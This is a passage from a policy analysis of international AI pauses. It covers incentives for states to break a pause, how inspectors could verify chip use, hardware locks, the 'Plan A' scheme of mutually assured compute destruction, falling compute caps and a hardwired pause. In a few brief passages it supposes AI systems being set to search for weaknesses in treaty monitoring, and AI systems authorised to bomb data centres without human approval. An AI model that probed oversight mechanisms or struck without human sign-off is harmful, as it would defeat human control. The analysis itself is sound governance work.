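States that expect to control what they build are more tempted to break a pause when a breakout would be faster, but other states may not be. Research during the pause makes it more reasonable to expect control, so the third premise of the argument from overhang is probably more accurate late in a pause than early on.

### Whether to break out now or later

A state that would gain from a breakout may still prefer to wait. Suppose a breakout is worth 1 today and 2 next year, because more chips would let the defector go further before anyone could react. If the rival breaks out first, the state loses 1. Let b be the chance that this happens during the year. Waiting is worth

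2(1 − b) − b = 2 − 3b,

which is more than 1 only if b is below one third.

Overhang can delay a breakout as well as encourage one, because a state that expects the prize to grow has a reason to wait. If the prize grew fivefold in a year, waiting would pay unless the rival had more than a 67 per cent chance of moving first. If it grew by only 30 per cent, that threshold would fall to 13 per cent. If the prize grew in step with computing power under Plan A, the reason to wait would be strongest in the first few years, when overhang was accumulating fastest, and would weaken once a large overhang had built up.

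This comparison leaves out the option of never breaking the pause. It describes governments that have already decided they would gain by breaking it, and each has to guess what the other has decided.

### Fear that the other side will move first

Rivals' guesses about each other can reinforce one another. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) investigates whether two rational players could start with a small chance of attack and be driven to a much larger one because each fears what the other fears. Schelling called this a multiplier effect.

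As an example based on the table of confidence levels above, suppose neither government knows how dangerous the other thinks AI is. There is a 10 per cent chance that the other puts the risk at 20 per cent and would break the pause anyway. There is a 30 per cent chance that it puts the risk at 35 per cent, and the same chance for 40 per cent and for 50 per cent.

A government that puts the risk at 35 per cent needs to be 93 per cent sure that its rival will comply. It can be at most 90 per cent sure, so it breaks out. The chance that the rival complies is then at most 60 per cent, which is too low for a government that puts the risk at 40 per cent. When that government breaks out too, the chance falls to 30 per cent, and even a government that puts the risk at 50 per cent breaks out. The pause fails although 90 per cent of the possible governments would have kept it if they had trusted their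 rival to comply. If the chance of a rival that breaks out regardless had been 5 per cent instead of 10, and 35 per cent of possible governments had put the risk at 35 per cent, every government except those that break out regardless could have complied.

Overhang makes this kind of fear harder to dispel, because the visible gap between the countries no longer shows how long a breakout would take. A government can also have good reason to worry about a rival that wants peace. Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* explained how states can go to war even if they agree about the facts, because they cannot rely on each other's promises about the future. This can happen when power shifts quickly. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both sides know the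 promise will be worthless once that state is dominant, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year for two years. War costs each of them 10 a year, and the winner takes all the income. The declining state would win 80 per cent of the time this year but only 20 per cent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to it. Next year the rising state could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it would leave its rival no more than 30. Even if the rising state handed over all 100 this year, peace would be worth at most 130 to the declining state, so the declining state attacks. Both would be better off if the rising state could credibly promise to hand over 45 next year as well.

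A first-strike advantage has the same effect. Powell showed that it amounts to a large, rapid shift in power, because a state that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent (summarised in Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007). A pause with a growing overhang could create both problems. The state with fewer good ways to respond would see its position weakening, and each state would know that whoever breaks the pause first may gain a decisive lead.

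A state in this position has alternatives to breaking out itself, such as attacking the rival's programme. The risk of such an attack makes breaking the pause less valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions an assumption it attributes to the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war. Aschenbrenner also seemed to assume that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. If war is worth zero to the defector, a 22 per cent chance of provoking one would eliminate the gain from a breakout in Gan's main example. The threat of war deters a slow breakout more than a fast one, which the rival may not notice in time.

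### How a foreseen collapse can bring itself forward

If governments can calculate roughly when a pause will stop being worth keeping, they may leave well before then. Suppose that, for each of two states, a year of the pause is worth 1 more than a year of racing, and a successful breakout brings a one-time gain of 3. Both expect the pause to collapse at the end of year 10. After year 7, each has less than 3 left to gain from complying, so each would break out. Once they realise this, they expect the collapse at year 7, so each would break out after year 4 instead. The same reasoning moves the date to year 1, and a pause expected to last only a year isn't worth joining.

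According to Abraham and colleagues, players who repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds cheat in every round. If the number is infinite or unknown, patient players can cooperate, because cheating now would lose them cooperation later. In the example above, a pause with a constant 10 per cent chance of collapse each year would have an expected life of about 10 years, however old it was, so a breakout worth 3 would never look attractive. If overhang raised the yearly chance to 40 per cent, the expected life would fall to 2.5 years and the breakout would become attractive.

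Superintelligence complicates the case for cooperation over many rounds. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* points out that the threat of future punishment does not deter a state if the first to reach a decisive capability ends the game. Abraham and colleagues allow for this by giving each round a fixed chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Suppose AGI gives an accelerating country an advantage of 1 after allowing for the danger, while restraint earns each country 0.1 for every round that ends without AGI. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI in each round stays below about 9 per cent. Abraham and colleagues suggest that future work could let this chance rise as knowledge accumulates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks from misuse and loss of control to a related model, and finds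 that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

The prediction of early collapse is much weaker for an assurance game. If complying is the best response to a compliant rival even in the last year, neither state has a reason to leave in the year before, and the reasoning that predicts early collapse never starts. A scheduled restart also avoids some of the problem, since it protects the last few months of the pause in Gan's model. The danger comes from an end that both sides foresee but haven't planned for, such as the point at which monitoring becomes too expensive.

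Real governments are unlikely to follow ten years of such reasoning step by step. But governments change, and a leader who expects to leave office before the benefits of a pause arrive has much the same incentive to break it as one who expects it to collapse.

### Wargames and perceived threats

In an online debate about a shutdown lasting decades, a supporter of Plan A said that their group had run a number of wargames of this sort of regime and that it often broke down. The supporter favoured measures to make leaving harder, but didn't say how many games the group had run or why players left. Wargames also compress years into hours, and players may be more willing than real governments to try something dramatic. The games are therefore modest evidence that long pauses are fragile, and hardly any evidence that overhang is the cause.

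Whether a government breaks a pause depends on what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs can differ greatly from measurements of who is ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that the perceived threat matters more than the measured lead. Amodei had written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people how large that lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded that American policy rested on the implicit view that a larger lead is always better.

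Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on general tests, yet many Americans believe that China is catching up or winning. Qian attributes this belief to claims that China has other advantages. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into equivalent computing power. Stories about researchers returning to China are also misleading, since 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Qian thinks that unless Americans address the anxiety behind such claims, "get ahead first" will always be an argument against slowing down.

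Qian is writing about whether the United States should slow down, not whether a state should break a treaty. But the same anxiety would affect a government's estimate of b, the chance that a rival moves first, which it has to make from incomplete information. In the waiting example, raising that estimate from 30 to 40 per cent is enough to make a government break the pause now, even if the rival has done nothing.

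Better measurements of capability would help only partly during a pause, because they would not show how far either country could get in secret. To calm exaggerated fears, inspectors would have to show each government both what its rival's current models can do and what the rival could do with its chips and methods.

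## Detecting and punishing a breakout in time

To stop a breakout, other governments have to detect it, decide on a response and carry it out before the defector gains a decisive advantage. Better inspection speeds up only the first step. If deciding and acting take as long as ever, or longer because more is at stake, deterrence will weaken as overhang grows.

### How long a response takes

The end of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961 shows how fast a government can respond when it faces few obstacles. The United States detected the Soviet tests without inspectors, ordered its own testing to resume four days later, and tested a bomb ten days after that. The table compares that pace with a slower and a faster response to an AI breakout. Apart from the 1961 figures, the numbers are illustrative.

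| Response | Detection | Decision | Action | Time to spare in a year-long breakout | In a 30-day breakout | In a 7-day breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inspections, then negotiation and a restarted programme | up to 30 days | 14 days | 30 days | 291 days | none | none |
| Continuous monitoring, then the pace of 1961 | 1 day | 4 days | 10 days | 350 days | 15 days | none |
| Continuous monitoring, a decision made in advance and a remote switch | 1 day | 1 day | minutes | 363 days | 28 days | 5 days |

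A pause with growing chip stocks could face all three speeds in turn. Davidson's estimate of how long an intelligence explosion would take falls from a year to about two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, gave a milder estimate in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He guessed that ten times as much computing power would make research about three times as fast. At that rate, the explosion would still last several days in 2040.

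As breakouts get shorter, detection has to speed up by a larger factor, because the response still takes time. Suppose deciding on a response and carrying it out take 5 days in total, and inspectors discover breakouts at random times. To have a 90 per cent chance of responding in time, inspectors would need to detect a year-long breakout in an average of 156 days, a 30-day one in 11 days and a 7-day one in 21 hours. Detection would therefore have to be 180 times faster for a week-long breakout than for a year-long one, which lasts 52 times as long.

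In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues that people who fear small covert projects should fear the largest legal ones more. If a covert project with few chips could reach superintelligence in two years, a leading company could probably do it in months. If progress instead depends heavily on computing power, a covert project will be slow and governments will have time to find it. This argument is reassuring about hidden chips, but it does not reduce the risk that a government seizes the chips held legally.

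### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because only a few companies design the advanced ones and a few factories make them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading chip makers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these with the chips each country declared, and would look for undeclared data centres using satellite images and electricity use. According to Astral Codex Ten, under Plan A auditors in the factories would make sure that new chips went to licensed data centres, and both governments would move their existing chips there too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount, location and use of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

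Counting chips isn't enough to tell what they are being used for. Plan A would therefore separate data centres that train models from those that only run them for customers, and would limit the speed of connections inside the second kind. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging large updates, whereas answering a customer mostly means sending text. One update for a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. A fast connection could carry that in about a second, but a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take 28 hours. Such a limit would clearly slow training, but nobody knows by how much, because researchers have done little training at such low speeds on a scale close to that of a leading company.

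Inspectors could also record what goes in and out of the chips and rerun a random sample of the work to check that it matches the declared program. This requires computations that give exactly the same result each time, which is already practical; the AI company Thinking Machines reports that it adds about 5 per cent to the cost. Inspectors may also want to wipe the chips' memory regularly, so that nobody can build up a forbidden model between checks, but the methods for this are less advanced. In an early test by the engineering company Amodo Design, proving that a rack of chips was clean took about a day and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

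AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown needn't wait for this equipment. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside AI companies in each other's countries, question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so giving inspectors access could be simple. The inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own.

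The proposal is more persuasive for a company hiding something from its own government than for one whose government is helping it cheat, because companies designed their internal records to track employees and experiments, not to withstand falsification by a state. Kokotajlo also objects that periodic audits might leave a company a month between visits to do as it liked. Officials might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research.

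| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Production records, satellite images, electricity use | how many chips exist and where the large sites are | usable now |
| Inspectors inside companies | which research and training is under way | needs no new technology, but rival states have not tried it |
| Limited connections and rerun samples | whether chips are training or serving customers | parts tested, no complete system |
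| Proofs that reveal nothing except compliance | whether a program followed the rules | far too slow for routine use |
| Rules built into chips | that a chip will refuse forbidden work | proposed, though some components exist |

Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building prototypes, test sites and a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that much engineering remains. The equipment may be cheap once it works. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost under 10 billion dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. If this estimate is right, the cost of monitoring declared chips is unlikely to make a pause collapse in the way Gan's model describes.

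Monitoring of declared chips could therefore go from monthly visits to a continuous record. But once detection takes only a few minutes, better inspection saves almost no more time, while the chip stock may keep growing.

Continuous records also produce false alarms. If companies run 100,000 jobs a day and the monitoring system wrongly flags one in 10,000, inspectors will have ten false alarms to investigate every day. A government can't threaten war over each of them, so some of the time saved by faster detection will go to deciding which alarms are real.

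### Rules enforced by the chips

Hardware could remove some of the delay by preventing violations instead of reporting them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss adding a small security processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done, or guarantee what the chip would and would not do.

These two uses lead to different kinds of agreement. Governments still have to respond to violations if the chips only provide evidence, whereas chips that enforce a set of rules prevent forbidden work from running. Aarne and Petrie compare the stability of both kinds in a simple model and conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that the model is crude, since each state either complies or defects and the outcomes are similarly simplified.

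Gan's payoffs, which are not part of their model, help to show what enforcement adds. Complying is worth 2.5 and a successful breakout 3.2. Suppose that locks on the chips stop 95 per cent of attempts. If a failed attempt costs nothing, trying is worth

0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 3.2 = 2.535,

which is still slightly more than complying. Locks alone reduce the chance of success but don't remove the temptation to try. However, a very small punishment is now enough. An average loss of 0.04 for each failed attempt would make trying worse than complying, and other governments could probably impose that much with sanctions. Under an agreement that only verifies, they would have to threaten a race.

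A design flaw could also make many locks fail at once, because every chip of the same type would have it. A government that found such a flaw might be able to unlock its whole legal stock, so the flaw would be more valuable if the stock were larger. The locks don't restrict chips made without the security processor, so governments would have to register and monitor those chips by other means.

States would have to trust the design before relying on it. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because developers built them for lower stakes and rushed them to market. They suggest an open international design, or a chip that works only when two security processors, made by rival blocs, both authorise it. Using two processors might raise the added cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. They think a basic system could be ready fairly quickly, and that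 a very secure one is possible with enough time.

Governments would also need to check production. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random one in a thousand finished devices in great detail. If a share p of the devices goes for testing and n of them are faulty, the chance of testing at least one faulty device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are faulty and 95 per cent if 3,000 are. The test is therefore good at catching the large-scale tampering that a breakout would need, but poor at catching a handful of altered chips, which might be enough to copy a powerful model out of a secure site.

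### When openness threatens security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival could exploit what it learns. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the inspections of Iraq after 1991.

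Overhang could make the problem worse. As breakouts become faster, inspectors need more detailed and more frequent information to detect them early enough. But the amount a government can safely reveal doesn't increase, and it may fall if its army and economy come to depend on the data centres under inspection. A level of openness that both sides accept at first might later be too little to detect a breakout and more than either government can safely allow.

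AI Frontiers partly answers this by arguing that rivals can steal most AI secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and spies can bribe insiders or break into networks, so inspectors would learn little that a determined state couldn't already find out. This is plausible for training methods, but less convincing for data centres' layout and military uses, which would help a rival plan an attack.

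AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. Counting warheads taught them very little about how to build one, but an inspector who reads an AI company's work logs to confirm that it is complying also learns exactly how to build its models, and so how to catch up with it.

Cryptography might remove the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. Although this method would protect secrets best, it is among the least ready for use, because producing a proof can take over a million times as long as the computation itself. Inspectors might, however, need proofs for only a tiny random sample of computations.

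### Plan A and mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A resolves the conflict between openness and secrecy by giving up most of the secrecy. Companies would publish everything that happens in the data centres where they do research and train models, but conversations with customers would stay private. Inspectors from the United States, China and perhaps neutral countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure that the published record was complete. They couldn't steal companies' methods, because those would already be public. Publication would also let companies in more countries catch up, which Plan A favours as a way to prevent a few companies or governments from controlling all the most powerful AI.

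The plan also deliberately makes each country's new data centres vulnerable. Under mutually assured compute destruction, the United States and China could each destroy the chips that the other had installed since the deal. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could work without this provision but would be riskier. He describes the provision as a fail-safe for a deal that has already broken down, for example because of a war over Taiwan.

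The United States and China would each have two ways to punish a breakout by the other. Each country's chips would need regular coded messages from the other country to keep working. Each country would also build its new data centres within easy reach of the other, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize the other's sites, though Kokotajlo expects that the owners would wreck their chips before letting an enemy have them.

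The foreign sites are meant to make war less likely. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Virginia, close to Washington, the United States might respond with a full-scale war. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying chips in a third country would satisfy the side that felt threatened and give both sides a reason to stop there. He thinks host countries would accept the risk in return for money, jobs and some influence over AI, since they too could threaten the data centres on their soil.

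Each country would keep as much computing power as it had before the deal, out of the other's reach. Destroying the rest would remove most of the hardware overhang, so an intelligence explosion that could take hours with the full stock might again take about a year. But the algorithmic overhang would remain, because both countries would still know every method published in the meantime.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a 2026 commentary, calls the arrangement a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced that term for a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI. MAIM needs no treaty because it relies on such projects being relatively easy to sabotage. Plan A would have states agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy, and would give them far more information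 about when to act.

The two also differ in how much the responding state stands to lose. Under Plan A, a state that destroys its rival's entire new chip stock must expect to lose its own, whereas a state that quietly sabotages one project may lose nothing. This makes Plan A's threat harder to use by mistake or in a minor quarrel, but also harder to believe.

### Davidson's objections and the replies

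Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation quickly enough. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Even if it were only half complete, the defector could have copied its new models and methods to a safe place, and would start well ahead in the race to rebuild. He also worries that a defector could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring, so he proposes giving all AI systems safeguards against helping with this.

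Kokotajlo proposes publishing the logs of research data centres as the work happens. Rival companies, foreign governments and independent scientists could read them, and competitors would have a strong incentive to point out anything dangerous. This would address slow detection of an open breakout well, because everyone would notice immediately if a country stopped publishing. It would work less well if the logs were false, or if they were accurate but experts disagreed about what they meant. Kokotajlo says he is most concerned that regulators will approve something dangerous.

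Destruction might be too slow as well. Davidson suggests that a defector could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. He would therefore ban each country from keeping any military forces near its own sites. The coded messages have an advantage here, because a chip that depends on them stops when they stop arriving, without the other side having to get a command through. If each message keeps a chip running for an hour, all the chips should stop within an hour, provided nobody has tampered with them. Plan A includes the foreign sites partly because politicians may not trust the technology to work.

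More than two capable parties would complicate matters. If Europe caught up, it might have some data centres within China's reach and others within America's. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout alone. It would have to rely on China to destroy the data centres within China's reach, and China might be working with Europe. Kokotajlo expects hard bargaining over who can destroy what and thinks it could prevent a good deal, though he is not especially worried.

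Davidson is most concerned that governments might choose not to destroy the chips even if they could do so in time. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a state from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim of a breakout from responding, because it would lose its own chips if it destroyed the defector's.

The choice can be put as a simple inequality. Let D be the harm to a state if its rival's breakout succeeds, r the reduction in the chance of that harm if the state destroys the rival's chips, and E the economic loss from the destruction of its own. Destroying the chips is worthwhile when

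rD > E.

Suppose D is 100 and E is 5 when the deal begins. The state should act if destruction would lower the chance of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. If the economy later depends so heavily on AI that E rises to 60, the state should act only if destruction would lower the chance by more than 60 points. The state might therefore tolerate a breakout in the tenth year that it would certainly have punished in the first.

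Faster breakouts may also lower r. If the defector has already copied out its models and methods, destroying its data centres does less to stop it. Davidson adds that the destruction would hurt China's position in the race that followed, by returning it to its old level of a tenth as many chips as the United States. But a race with the full stock would be very fast and dangerous, so destroying the stock might prevent more harm than it would have early on. That raises r or D, though no one knows how far it offsets the rising cost.

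Davidson points out that destroying chips alone wouldn't be enough, because a defector with intact factories could quickly replace them, and a large population of robots could rebuild the factories. Plan A would therefore place factories and robots in special zones where the rival could destroy them too. In practice this could mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that the chip maker Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its products, and he expects far greater pressure against carrying out this threat.

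Kokotajlo agrees that the costs would be huge and would grow, but considers this desirable because he doesn't want governments to destroy each other's chips over a tariff. If a company began research that other countries thought worrying but not catastrophic, they would use ordinary diplomacy and sanctions. They would destroy chips only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's imminent takeover of the world. The more frightening a project was, the less likely it would be to go ahead.

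When the 80,000 Hours interviewer pressed him, Kokotajlo described how the threat could fail. A new American president favours faster AI, and companies present evidence that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are not fully convinced, but the project will probably be fine, and they are unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger that may not exist. The United States goes ahead, and they don't carry out the threat. Kokotajlo considers this outcome better than the present course because the world would have had several more years to study the risks.

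His reply defends Plan A as a whole better than it defends the threat. He shows that a failed deal may still have been worthwhile, but agrees with Davidson that governments may tolerate a breakout they think is only moderately dangerous. A careful defector would attempt that kind of breakout, and would have a strong incentive to make its project look safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, adds that the deal contains no decision procedures, so governments that disagreed about the danger would have no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

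A government would find it easier to threaten a temporary shutdown. If chips accounted for 60 per cent of national income, losing them for two weeks would cost about 2.3 per cent of a year's income, and governments could switch them off first and investigate afterwards. The coded messages might allow this if the chips could be restarted. But governments would also be tempted to use a cheap, reversible shutdown in a trade dispute, and Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high to prevent that abuse.

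Davidson suggests handing enforcement to highly reliable AI systems as the overhang grows. They would bomb data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make punishment fast and the threat of it credible, but an error would be catastrophic. If each side's system had a 1 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be 18 per cent.

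A reader of Forethought's post thought that good enough verification would meet most of these objections. It would answer the objection about detection and might help with the speed of destruction. It wouldn't make a government more willing to destroy its own economy, except by leaving less doubt about what its rival had done. The fourth premise therefore looks weakest on detecting breakouts that use declared chips and strongest on the will to punish them.

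### Freezing hardware instead

Davidson would rather ban new chips and factories while software advances slowly, to avoid creating such a large stock. Developers would start with AI systems less capable than Plan A's but fairly easy to control, and use them to help study more efficient designs that reason in forms people can't read. He argues that somebody has to learn to make such designs safe eventually, and that starting slowly would leave time to pause when problems appeared.

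Limiting chips helps deter defection mainly because a defector would have to build chips after breaking the deal. Kokotajlo says in the 80,000 Hours interview that this takes a long time, whereas if a deal that limited algorithms broke down, everyone could immediately combine better methods with all the chips built in the meantime. Other governments would also probably notice a defector building chips, and they could respond without wrecking an economy that depended on a vast number of new ones.

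Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and says he would be very happy with it. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project likewise describes a version that mainly limits computing power as a possible answer to Davidson, and says it would be easier to enforce. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that heavy restrictions on chip supply could buy 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving, and counted this among about five plans that could compete with Plan A.

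Kokotajlo still sees reasons to prefer more chips besides the greater safety of familiar designs. Governments can destroy data centres but can't uninvent an algorithm. Safe designs may also need more computing power than unsafe ones. If they need ten times as much, a country with a growing stock of chips will have enough after a year or two, while a country with a frozen stock must accept much slower progress.

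A reader of Forethought's post also considered software harder to predict and govern than chips. Officials can observe how fast the number of chips grows, but a new kind of algorithm might suddenly let AI systems learn from far less data. This could shorten a breakout without any new data centre for satellites to photograph.

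## Limits that tighten as training becomes cheaper

Better training methods weaken a pause defined by a cap on training compute, even if everybody complies with it. The same amount of computation trains a more capable system each year, so the best permitted system gets closer to a dangerous one, and a developer who breaks the pause has less work left to build one.

### What happens to a fixed cap

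If efficiency grows by a factor a each year, then t years after signing, a training run at the cap achieves what would have taken aᵗ times the cap on the first day. The cap has lost a factor of 100 after

ln 100 / ln a years.

To keep the permitted capability constant, the cap has to fall by the same factor a every year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a fixed cap to lose a factor of 100 | Cap needed after three years to match 10²⁴ FLOP at the start |
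|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 60x (catch-up only) | 1.1 years | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The 60x catch-up rate matters only if governments set the cap well below the level of existing systems. Once permitted developers catch up, the lower rates would be a better guide.

Lowering the cap holds permitted capability steady but does much less to preserve breakout time. Suppose that on the day of signing a dangerous system would take 1,000 times the computation the cap allows, and that methods improve 3x a year. Suppose also that a defector can build on the best permitted system and only has to do the remaining computation. In units of the original cap, the remaining computation is then as follows.

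| Years since signing | Total for a dangerous system | Left to do under a fixed cap | Left to do under a falling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 111 | 110 | 111 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.5 | none, since the system is legal | 0.5 |

For the first four years, a fixed cap and a falling cap give almost the same result, because better methods shorten the breakout under either one. The falling cap matters later, because under a fixed cap anyone could openly train the dangerous system after 6.3 years. A falling cap also prevents defectors from using more capable legal systems to help with their research. But to keep the breakout from getting faster, governments would also have to cut the computing power a defector could use by the same factor each year.

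### From Yudkowsky's ceiling to a draft treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in Time magazine in March 2023 a ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He thought the six-month halt then under discussion did not go far enough.

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the same institute wrote the idea into a draft treaty. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train older models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

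Within 120 days, each country would also have to move every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues chose this number to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a prohibited run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. But if training methods improved 3x a year, after 4.2 years the same 16 chips could train in a week what would have taken two years at the start. The limit on undeclared chips would therefore also have to fall by a factor of three each year, reaching a single H100 after two and a half years.

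The draft's main answer is to stop efficiency from growing by restricting research on more efficient training, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. The two governments could also limit how many AI chips factories make each year, so that nobody built up the capacity for a quick breakout. If all this worked, neither kind of overhang would grow much and the response window would stay close to its original length. Scher and colleagues set the cap low partly as a buffer in case some research continued anyway. The approved medium-sized runs would help inspectors notice such research by showing how capable a system of a given size had become.

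### Limits set by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal to set limits by breakout time bases the choice of which systems to permit on how long governments need to respond. It calls for a breakout to take at least one year, to allow for slow institutions, and for the estimate to be two to three years, because it could be badly wrong. Governments can still respond if an estimate of three years turns out to be one, but they may not be able to if an estimate of one year turns out to be four months.

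The proposal defines dangerous AI as systems that can improve themselves without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack. The author thought AI companies were one to two years from self-improving systems, so a limit at the current frontier would fall short of the proposal's goal from the start. The author therefore suggests destroying the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models.

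Destroying weights can't set anyone back further than the best model the public has already downloaded. The author put such models six to eight months behind the leaders. Adding this to one to two years gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which may or may not meet the target. A defector with fewer chips than today's leading companies would need longer, so the proposal treats models and chips as partial substitutes. If the authority permitted a stronger model, it would let each owner have fewer chips. If someone leaked a method that made training 20 per cent more efficient, the authority might order the best permitted model deleted and go back to a weaker one.

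This design directly addresses the incentive to defect by trying to keep the time others have to respond constant. But governments couldn't confirm that a rival had deleted anything. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Peter Barnett (2026) argues that a state may be unable to prove it has destroyed every copy of a model even if it has. The weights of the best downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a model that needed 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. A government that kept a copy could break out in 12 to 24 months while its rivals believed it needed 18 to 32. Each further withdrawal would give every government the same opportunity to cheat. Barnett concludes that it would be far less costly to avoid training such models at all.

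### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a hardwired pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making chips that can only run approved ones. Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, wrote in the Indian newspaper Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training efficiency improves. In the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Holliday estimated about ten years and said the plan assumed that both the United States and China took part.

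The new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Some designs would build an approved model's weights into the circuit. Companies already make such chips, but each one soon becomes obsolete when a newer model comes out. A pause would remove that drawback. The old chips would stay under inspection until the new ones replaced them. Scientists might still use some of the old chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

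A hardwired pause would greatly reduce the number of training chips a defector could seize. Under Plan A, a government that broke the deal could use a vast legal stock of chips for training. Some years into a hardwired pause, most legal chips would be useless for training, so the government would have to hide old chips or start making new ones. In Gan's model, growth in chips shortens the follower's catch-up time, and a hardwired pause would stop the growth in chips that can train models.

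Fithian stresses that a violation would have to be large. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, a run that would be very hard to pass off as ordinary customer service. But if efficiency grew 3x a year, repeating it in the same time would take about 11,000 chips after two years, 400 after five and only 2 after ten. Even a system that needed 1,000 times as much computation would take only about 1,700 chips by the tenth year. If a research ban held the gain to 1.2x a year, repeating Astra's training would still take about 16,000 chips after a decade. The ten-year estimate is therefore plausible only if research slows a great deal.

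Mint acknowledges that more efficient training could make defection easier to hide. It responds that a defector's later losses may outweigh its immediate gains, but the prospect of later losses wouldn't deter a state that expects its breakout to be decisive.

Building a model into a chip also makes the permitted level harder to lower. If regulators later decided the model was too capable, its owners would have to scrap the hardware. Chips that can only run models can let a model work on a problem for longer, which often improves the result. An approved model that was good at AI research could use that time to find more efficient training methods, and a covert project could apply them on hidden chips.

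The paper warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Those companies would have a strong interest in keeping the pause, while a country with few approved models of its own would have less interest in keeping it and might be more tempted to break it.

### Who a lower limit would reach

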